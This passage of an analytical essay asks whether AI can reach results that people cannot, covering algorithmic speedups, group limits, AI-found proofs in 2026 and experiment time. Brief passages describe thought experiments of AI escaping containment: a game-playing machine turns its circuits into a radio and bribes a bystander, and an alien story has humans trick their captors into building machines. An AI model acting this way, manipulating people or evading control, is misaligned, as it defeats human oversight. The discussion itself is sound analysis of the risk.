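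The argument about strings of symbols has a similar gap, because a language model also takes in and produces finite strings. Even if people are missing something as basic as questions, it doesn't follow that an AI would have it. Genewein and colleagues discuss the reverse worry, which they call the *abstraction barrier*, that systems trained mainly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. They leave open whether the barrier is real, but if it is, an individual AI might surpass people only in speed and memory, as in Vinge's weak form. Wolpert expects humanity's successors, which may be networks of AI systems, to have greater cognitive abilities than people within 50 to 100 years, and he suggests asking them what people are missing.

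None of these writers gives a confirmed example of an outcome that an AI can reach and people never could, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm one. If an AI built a working machine that nobody could reproduce or explain after a century of study, that would be strong evidence but not proof, because people might still succeed later.

### Faster thinking and better methods

Even if two minds could both solve a problem eventually, the one with the better method might finish millions of years sooner. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, so adding 1 to the size doubles the work. Thinking a thousand times faster then adds only about 10 to the size a mind can handle in a given time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Dividing the work perfectly among everyone on Earth would add about 33. A better method can make the number of steps grow more slowly with size. With a method that takes *n*³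 steps, a problem of size 60 would take 216,000 steps instead of about a billion billion, and one person doing a step per second by hand could finish in two and a half days of nonstop work.

Many problems have no known method that good, but smaller improvements are also worth a lot. In the travelling salesman problem, which Deutsch uses as his example of a computation that can outlast the universe, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The obvious method is to measure every possible route. A method from the 1960s works out the shortest path through each small group of cities, writes it down, and uses those results for larger groups. For 20 cities the difference looks like this, even if measuring a whole route counts as a single step:

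| Method | Steps | At one step a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every route | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 billion years | 1,900 years |
| Build up from smaller groups | 4.5 × 10⁷ | 1.4 years | 45 seconds |

A person with the better method finishes in 17 months and must keep about five million notes, while a mind that thinks a million times faster but measures every route needs 1,900 years. In this example, the faster mind would do better to stop measuring routes and look for another method, as a clever mind would.

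Genewein and colleagues make the same point about the history of AI. They argue that giving more computing power to a program that searches blindly fails in virtually every domain beyond toy examples, including chess. Breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for instance by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing out every continuation.

Slower minds can also find better methods. Human mathematicians found the better way to plan the salesman's trip, and a group with enough time may find the next improvement too. But a group that has not found the method by the deadline cannot do the job, even though every step of the method is easy. So a better mind can satisfy the group claim without unimaginable concepts if it finds a method years before the group would, on a task whose deadline falls in between.

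### Whether numbers can replace quality

Searching a forest for a lost child divides well among a large group, whereas a long calculation in which every line depends on the one before hardly divides at all. Most projects are a mixture. If a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* people share the rest perfectly, the group finishes faster than one person by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

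If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten people finish about five times faster than one person, a thousand people finish just under ten times faster, and no group can do better than ten times. A single mind that thinks a thousand times faster also speeds up the sequential tenth, so it finishes a thousand times faster if all the work is thinking.

Researchers working in parallel also repeat one another's work, so economists who model research often assume that doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli objects to another assumption in the standard models, that everyone's effort can be added up into a single quantity. If it could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli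 finds this implausible, and his own model includes tasks that a less capable researcher cannot do at all.

Whether he is right depends on what the students are missing. Suppose a project needs one particular idea, and each student has a one in a thousand chance of thinking of it within a year. With 3,000 students, there is a 95% chance that at least one will think of it, which meets the standard of reliability suggested earlier. If each student's chance is one in a billion, reaching 95% takes three billion students, and if it is zero, no number of students is enough.

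Even the first case is optimistic. The calculation assumes that the students think independently, although they have probably read the same textbook. It also assumes that someone can pick out the good idea from 3,000 proposals, which may take someone as able as Radford. And each test of a proposal may need computers or laboratory time that the group doesn't have. More people can most easily make up for lower ability when good ideas are easy to recognise, as with the code to a lock, which anyone can check by trying it.

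In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move and had about a day to think about it. Kasparov won a difficult game in 62 moves. The World played far better than its average member would have, but four strong young players advised the voters, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did much of the analysis that guided the team. The close game is therefore poor evidence that many weak players can match a strong one. The World could also play a good move only if it won the vote, and one game is not enough to estimate how often the World would have won.

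Examples like these are harder to interpret when a group has unlimited time, because some first-year students may eventually become as good as Radford, and a group that can wait 20 years can train people for the job. Tadepalli's point is most convincing when the group has to rely on the members it already has.

### Civilisation as the problem-solver

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks it is a mistake to compare individual minds. According to the summary of his 2017 essay quoted in Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation, and each brain is one module of a much larger system. He thinks the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do.

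Chollet was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. According to an extract in Mind Matters (2018), he pointed out that billions of people have lived and died without any of them designing a greater intelligence. He reasoned that if one person could do it in a lifetime, someone would have done it by now. This is reasonable evidence about what a person can do alone, but much weaker evidence about the future, since almost all of those people lived before computers existed and few of them tried.

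The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* in 2017. The reply quotes Chollet's complaint that the usual story of an intelligence explosion equates intelligence with the problem-solving ability of individuals. He has a point, but the individual brain still matters. A chimpanzee that grows up in a house full of books doesn't learn to read them. Civilisation can build only on the abilities a brain brings to it, and a different kind of brain might learn more from the same books than a human brain does.

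If Chollet is right about people, it is fair to compare an AI with an organised society and its tools, and the claim about one person is of little interest. But an AI trained on a society's books and software also draws on civilisation. The remaining question is whether a society of AI systems could organise itself in ways that a human society cannot.

### What human groups cannot imitate

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. People have a substitute for each of them, with varying success:

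| Digital advantage | Nearest human substitute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast reading and writing | Sharing the reading among many people | Nobody has read all of it |
| Faster thinking | Dividing up the work | Sequential steps still take human time |
| Larger working memory | Paper and databases | A person can attend to only a few items at once |
| Moving to better hardware | Better tools | The brain stays the same |
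| Exact copies, memories included | Teaching | It takes years, and much gets lost |
| Direct sharing of experience | Talking and writing | Both are slow, and some skills are hard to put into words |

The third row is a problem for Deutsch's claim that people can simply add memory. Wolpert notes that people can hold no more than about seven separate items in mind at once. A filing cabinet stores millions more, but a connection between two files goes unnoticed until someone thinks of them together. A person could compare the files two at a time, but a million files make about 500 billion pairs, which would take some 16,000 years to compare at one pair a second.

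Copying is the advantage human groups are furthest from matching. When an outstanding researcher dies, most of their know-how is lost, and a new researcher takes decades to grow up and train. Genewein and colleagues estimate that an organisation running one artificial researcher could run about 20 within hours if it takes computers away from other work, or within weeks if it has to install new ones. Each copy would start with all the original's experience. The organisation could also pause a copy for years and resume it where it left off, whereas a human group that spends two centuries on a problem has to hand it over in writing every few decades.

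Sharing experience directly would also change how large a group can get before coordination slows it down. A chief executive who talks to each of 10,000 employees for ten minutes needs 1,667 hours, most of a working year, which is one reason companies have layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI in the same job could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to everyone. Human colleagues have to tell each other what they have learned, but in some designs identical AI systems could pool the parameter changes each makes as it learns, so that all of them learn from what happened to one.

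None of these advantages proves the unlimited-time claim on its own, because each saves time or replaces people. They do support the group claim, because a project might need a thousand researchers with the same rare skill by the end of the month, and no human organisation could produce them.

A thousand copies of one researcher share that researcher's blind spots, so they think even less independently than students with the same textbook. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far near-identical language models can get the same benefit. They say that today's AI collectives often gain from working in parallel, but gain less from specialising.

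Slow communication may even have helped people think well. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people had to develop compact, general ideas about the world and each other because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can transmit everything has less need to work out what matters. AI systems learn some of these ideas from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough for them to form equally good ideas of their own.

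## Finding moves, proofs and plans that people had missed

A new idea can make something possible without any new equipment. Cholera kills by dehydration, and about half of severe cases are fatal without treatment. In the 1960s, researchers learned that the gut absorbs salty water far better if the water also contains sugar. A litre of clean water with six teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt is therefore enough to save most patients. When the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis used such a mixture in a refugee camp in India in 1971, the death rate among patients fell from as much as 30% to under 4%. People had had sugar, salt and water for centuries without knowing how to combine them to treat cholera.

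Four different barriers can keep people from an action that they have the physical means to take. All four can occur with a lock:

| Barrier | With the lock | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the option | Nobody considers that the code might be a date | A hint |
| Nobody could find it in time | The code is a date, but an hour is enough to try only 720 of them | More time or a better search |
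| Nobody could check it | Someone proposes a code, but one wrong entry locks the door for good | A safe test |
| Nobody could understand it when shown | The code works, but nobody can see how its finder worked it out | An explanation, or years of study |

The first two barriers disappear as soon as someone shares the answer. The third can remain, because people given a six-digit code may have no way to tell whether to trust it. People can usually use an answer without understanding it. They can type in a code without knowing where it came from, but doing so won't make them any better at opening the owner's next lock.

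Any one of these barriers is enough to establish the group claim if it delays people past the deadline, but the unlimited-time claim requires a barrier that people could never overcome.

### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a superintelligence to find many options that people would never think of. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to a particular mind, if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that mind to find all the best strategies, and if people don't know enough about how the domain works to easily rule out the outcome in question.

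Noughts and crosses is not rich for an adult. It has only 5,478 possible positions, and anyone who learns a few rules can always draw, even against a superintelligence. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website that Yudkowsky wrote for, adds that a machine playing the game is also a physical object. It might get its transistors to act as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A player in a real chess game can likewise bribe the other with sweets, move pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. Yudkowsky concludes that almost all real problems are rich, or may be for all anyone knows.

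An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot foresee every strategy it might use. The usual reason is that it is smarter than they are. In Arbital's example, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it did. But an agent that is worse than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they seldom look. In 2022, researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by luring it into a particular blunder. Human amateurs could easily beat the new program. One amateur, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo.

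Yudkowsky also suggests assuming at least a one in three chance that people cannot contain, in this sense, the strategies of any superintelligence that can do more than report which statements have proofs. This is a cautious working assumption, and nobody has measured the actual chance.

### The air conditioner in the 10th century

Yudkowsky describes a stronger case, in which people would not recognise the agent's plan as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the 10th century who had to cool a house might have suggested building it somewhere colder, or running water from a stream through the living room. Given the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not have expected it to work, because they did not know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature, or that electricity could drive a compressor. Yudkowsky thinks that for most of today's problems, the best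 solution people could find using all of modern science is one that people in the 10th century could not have verified.

This example is weak evidence about intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in a thousand years, so the difference between the two centuries comes almost entirely from accumulated knowledge. The available resources also differed. A full explanation of the air conditioner would not have helped a 10th-century builder much, because nobody could supply the electricity, sealed copper tubing or refrigerant.

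The sugar and salt mixture is a fairer test, since the ingredients existed. A 10th-century doctor would have had no reason to believe in it, but could have tried it on 20 patients, and probably at least 19 would have lived. If half would otherwise have died, the chance of this happening by luck is about 1 in 50,000. So people who cannot recognise a good plan on paper may still be able to check it quickly by trying it. Yudkowsky's stronger case is most worrying where a trial is too slow or too dangerous, or whoever proposes the plan may be lying about what it does.

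Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to argue by induction. Earlier generations had no idea what they were missing, and he sees little reason to think that ours is the first to know all the relevant laws. That seems right, but it took people centuries of observation to get from cooling with streams to cooling with compressors, and an AI that starts from today's libraries has the same observations as everyone else. To be as far ahead of us as we are of the 10th century, it would have to see much more in the data people already have, or run new experiments, which also take time.

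### Options that nobody considered

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play in such a position. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would choose the move at 1 in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

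Lee saw the same board and could have put a stone in the same place. Professionals could also explain afterwards what the move achieved, so habit seems to have been the main obstacle. AlphaGo overlooked strong moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played one that AlphaGo had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly and lost.

Some of the mathematical results of 2026 also seem to be ones that people had overlooked. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten problems by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which became the company's flagship model that September. Generating the text needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. According to Scientific American, the key step in one of the results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019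 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The magazine attributes it to superhuman patience in assembling pieces rather than a profound leap.

People can follow that result and could have reached it, since both papers had been in print for years. But someone had to connect them, and a system that has read nearly everything has an advantage in making such connections, even if it never has a deep idea.

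Published successes don't show how often such a search fails. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested this on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen in advance, with a fixed budget for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run. If every problem had the same 3% chance of being solved, a second run would solve at least one of the 68 about 87% of the time, still short of 95%. More likely, the problems differ a lot in difficulty, and a second run would solve the same two. Astra therefore can't yet reliably solve whichever Erdős problem someone names on that budget. The result also doesn't show that people couldn't have solved those two, because many of Erdős's problems have attracted few serious attempts.

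### Getting there first

A famous problem is different, because many able people have already tried it for a long time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

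Here *u* is the velocity of the fluid, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. Under the official rules, an example with an outside force settles the question if the force stays smooth.

It is hard to find a flow that blows up under a smooth force *f*. One can easily pick a velocity that blows up and use the equation to work out the force it requires, but that force usually blows up too. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms must grow without limit but cancel so exactly that what remains for *f* is smooth.

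OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced such a flow on 8 September. It is a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that work through tasks on their own, found the proof in 88 hours using an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 740 years to read them all. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

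People would probably have solved this problem too, and fairly soon. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built a blow-up out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and lacked only a smooth force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had a machine-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

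So no group of unaided people could have found the proof in a week, though one probably could have in ten years. Even the one-week limit is less clear-cut with modern tools, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were themselves using AI, including OpenAI's. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so in six years a run that cost $8 million would cost about $2,000, which almost any research group could afford.

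OpenAI's staff also guided the agents. They told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in some 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI began the effort because it had heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is useful because people can infer from it that a search is likely to succeed.

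Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more than the rumour. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that checking the mathematics by computer, which anyone can do, can't establish where the ideas came from.

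A similar dispute followed a claim in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If so, people had already made at least part of the discovery and can presumably understand it. In Luuk's terms, the group's findings would count towards Claude's knowledge rather than its intelligence. We would need to compare the findings the group shared with Claude's output to know what Claude added.

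The most famous of these results is also the hardest to place. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

once mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, including those for which the sum itself has no finite value. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If so, the count of prime numbers never strays far from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

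Few people had expected this so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. These forecasts suggest that people would have needed decades. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. He says it is far from ready, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If someone can complete it, a person working without AI was on the way to the same result at about the same time.

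Alpöge's proof was also joint work. He chose the approach and steered it towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, he credits Claude with suggesting that a crucial chain of transformations should have length √*X* for a sum with *X* terms. Alpöge was amazed, and then asked what else the length could have been. The step may have been hard to think of but easy to accept once suggested, like move 37.

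### Checking an answer that nobody has read

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of computer code. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. A computer can check it because the code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can verify step by step. A few years earlier, there might have been no way to check a proof this long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has versions in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

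A kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that is not the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. Someone can also redefine the ordinary whole numbers so that a statement looks like a famous theorem but means something different.

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

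1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it beforehand.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

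This makes an error in the Riemann proof very unlikely. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* states that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed that the code proves the real hypothesis, but the communities' third check did confirm it. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is right.

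Other results are less secure. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released, Hindustan Times reported in late November.

The largest batch came from OpenAI in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.) Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking by computer that they were internally consistent,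 without understanding any of them. Someone who knows the field still has to check that each formal statement matches the problem in its manuscript, and there are several hundred to check. Until then, it is too early to say how many of the results people could have reached themselves or can follow.

Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean. If an AI proposed a drug for reasons nobody could follow, people would have to test it on cells, animals and patients. They could still find out whether it works, as the 10th-century doctor could have, but the tests would take years rather than a day.

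### Following what a machine has found

Go and chess players have had the longest time to learn from machines that surpass them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from familiar sequences more often, and their new moves became better.

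The players clearly used the machines' discoveries. It is harder to tell from these data whether they understood the discoveries, because a player who memorises the openings a program rates highest will also score well when a program evaluates the moves.

A chess experiment tested understanding more directly. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of moves but were rare in human games. They kept only those that another chess program could learn from examples, reasoning that people might be able to learn them too. Four top grandmasters first solved puzzles built on these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same kind.

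All four did better the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain was about one extra puzzle. With four people and no comparison group, some of the improvement could be practice or luck. The experiment also deliberately excluded any pattern that seemed impossible to teach. It is therefore decent evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program knows, but not that they can learn all of it.

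Mathematicians are at a much earlier stage. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper runs to 166 pages, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, but he thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

Even Alpöge does not understand everything in his Riemann proof. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". But the proof is quickly becoming easier to study. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that within five days a team at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. At ten seconds a line, that is five weeks of reading instead of 24 years. (Alpöge had also claimed that the written proof was over 250,000 pages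 long, but later said this was a joke.) Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has begun to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from three AI systems. His draft is 265 pages and still incomplete.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument is not a proof unless people can understand it and gain insight from it. For the question of what people can do, the label matters less than how they want to use the result. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now treat those consequences as true, even though, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

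People cannot yet use the method on other problems, though many mathematicians had wanted a proof mainly so that they could. The same is true of Navier–Stokes. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the existence of an infinitely fast vortex in an idealised fluid has no immediate practical use. Buckmaster hopes that a deeper understanding of the equations will lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. To build those models, engineers will need an explanation they can work with, and the Lean file doesn't contain one.

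## How far experiments limit what faster thinking can achieve

The *test time* of an idea is how long it takes to test whether the idea works, however fast the thinker is. Computers can check a 17-million-line proof within a day, but an apple breeder has to wait several years to taste the fruit of a new tree.

Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

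$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Time spent waiting for experiments limits the gain from faster thinking, just as sequential steps limit how much a group gains by dividing its work. If thinking takes up three years of a ten-year project and becomes 1,000 times faster, it shrinks to about a day, but the project still takes seven years. Making thinking a million times faster instead would save only about one more day.

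| Share of the ten years spent thinking | Time needed if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7 years |
| 70% | 3 years |
| 90% | 1 year |
| 99% | 40 days |
| 100% | 4 days |

Real projects are hard to assign to a row. Researchers also think while they wait for results, and speeding up that thinking saves no time.

Vaccine development can be an extreme case. The American company Moderna settled the design of its covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. The US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Nearly all of the 11 months in between went on making the vaccine and testing it on volunteers, so a mind that could design it instantly would have saved two days. (The design took only two days because scientists had spent years studying related viruses, and a faster mind might have shortened those years.)

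### Needing fewer tests

The formula assumes the project needs the same experiments as before, but a better thinker may be able to skip some. If the seven years of waiting consist of 14 half-year experiments in a row, and a better thinker needs only four of them, the project takes two years.

A thinker can also learn more from each test. If the keypad lock clicks faintly whenever someone presses the right digit in the right place, a person who notices this can enter 000000, then 111111, and so on up to 999999, and write down which places click. Those ten attempts reveal the whole code, and an eleventh opens the lock, all in under a minute. Someone who doesn't notice the clicks may need 58 days.

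Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* presents an extreme version of this idea. In a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and people read the changes as ones and zeros. The signal stops after about four million bits, and another batch arrives ten years later. By then the best scientists have worked out that the first batch may be a picture of a world with five dimensions. The second and third batches show how things in that world move, and by the fifth, the scientists' predictions are almost exactly right.

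The senders turn out to be rather dim, and they live so slowly that three days for them is half a billion years for people. In that time, people learn how the senders' computer networks work and trick one of the senders into mixing some vials, whose contents assemble into tiny machines. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

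The people in the story experience half a billion years in three days. That is a speed advantage of about 60 billion times, which is 6,000 times the advantage Bostrom gives for electronics over neurons. We therefore learn more from the story about what a civilisation could infer with almost unlimited thought than about what an AI could infer in a week.

An obvious objection is that no amount of thought reveals how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, though a single glance would. If every number from zero to ten is equally likely, ten thousand scientists who think for a billion years have the same 9% chance of guessing right as a child who answers at once.

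Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind this objection. He says that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that you can't learn anything about a quantity from data unrelated to it. But he argues that people are nowhere near these limits. Both sides can therefore agree about the fingers example and still disagree about how many real problems are like it.

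The apple is partly a problem of this kind. In video shot at 30 frames a second, it falls about 2 centimetres between the first frame and the third. Relativity changes that distance by roughly one part in a billion, or less than the width of an atom, so a webcam could not show whether Einstein or Newton was right. Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would have thought of Einstein's theory, perhaps while still preferring Newton's. It would need a better measurement before it could rely on either theory.

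Sometimes an agent can act before knowing which theory is right, by choosing a plan that works either way. Relativity predicts that clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Some people doubted this before the launch of a test satellite in 1977, so engineers gave its clock a correction that they could switch on later. They watched the clock for about 20 days and then switched on the correction. They still needed the test, but planning for both results meant they didn't have to launch a second satellite.

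### Archimedes and the missing observations

Luuk argues that observations matter more than Yudkowsky allows. On a scale where prehistoric knowledge is 0 and the discovery of relativity is 1,000, he places Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. He thinks no mind could have gone from 150 to 950 in a lifetime. He applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a superintelligence could not deduce quantum field theory from classical mechanics without guidance from evidence, or work out the structure of DNA from what people knew before X-ray crystallography.

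The example is weaker against Yudkowsky than it looks, because Archimedes had one lifetime and few colleagues, while the civilisation in the story has many people of Einstein's ability and spends ten years on each frame. Archimedes also had more evidence than he could use. Classical physics implies that a hot object should give off unlimited ultraviolet light, so any blacksmith's forge in Syracuse was evidence against that theory.

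But the forge would not have revealed the mass of the electron or the shape of DNA. Luuk seems right about particular facts like these, but less clearly so about general laws. A general law affects almost everything, so a good enough mind may find traces of it in ordinary observations. A particular fact, such as whether a certain molecule damages the liver, may leave no trace in anyone's records until somebody looks.

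Luuk also replies that discoveries made by reasoning become knowledge only once someone confirms them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Whether such a delay matters depends on how the theory will be used. Someone who is 99% sure of a theory can often act on it before confirmation, but probably shouldn't if that means giving a new drug to a million people.

### A model of choosing what to test

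Luuk's model of research makes intelligence a matter of choosing what to test. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share *r* are productive, meaning that confirming them would improve what the researcher can do. With probability β, the researcher picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise, the researcher picks one at random, which still turns out to be productive with probability *r*. The chance that the next test is a success is therefore

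$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it. The *intelligence multiplier* is how many times longer the less intelligent researcher has to wait for a success:

$$M = \frac{\pi(\beta_{\text{high}})}{\pi(\beta_{\text{low}})}$$

Luuk's main comparison is between an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the multiplier is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. It approaches 9 as productive hypotheses become rarer:

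| Share of productive hypotheses | Tests per success, β = 0.1 | Tests per success, β = 0.9 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | 10 | 1.1 | 9 |

To check the formula, Luuk simulated researchers exploring 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after confirming others. Most settings also included hypotheses that led nowhere. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Across six settings, the superintelligent researcher finished 1.8 to 8.9 times faster than the ordinary one.

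Even a perfect chooser (β = 1) needed 902 units in the basic physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Both figures amount to about nine tests, so the gap comes almost entirely from the hundredfold difference in test time, which Luuk assumed. The simulation illustrates well how slow tests limit even a perfect chooser, but it isn't independent evidence that real tests are slow.

Luuk points out that the multiplier can grow without the superintelligent researcher getting any faster. When most of the knowledge already exists and there are no duds, the multiplier is 1.8. Adding three duds for every real possibility raises it to 7.5, because the ordinary researcher wastes more tests. The superintelligent researcher takes 13 units instead of 12, so a mind can be far ahead of people and still make slow progress.

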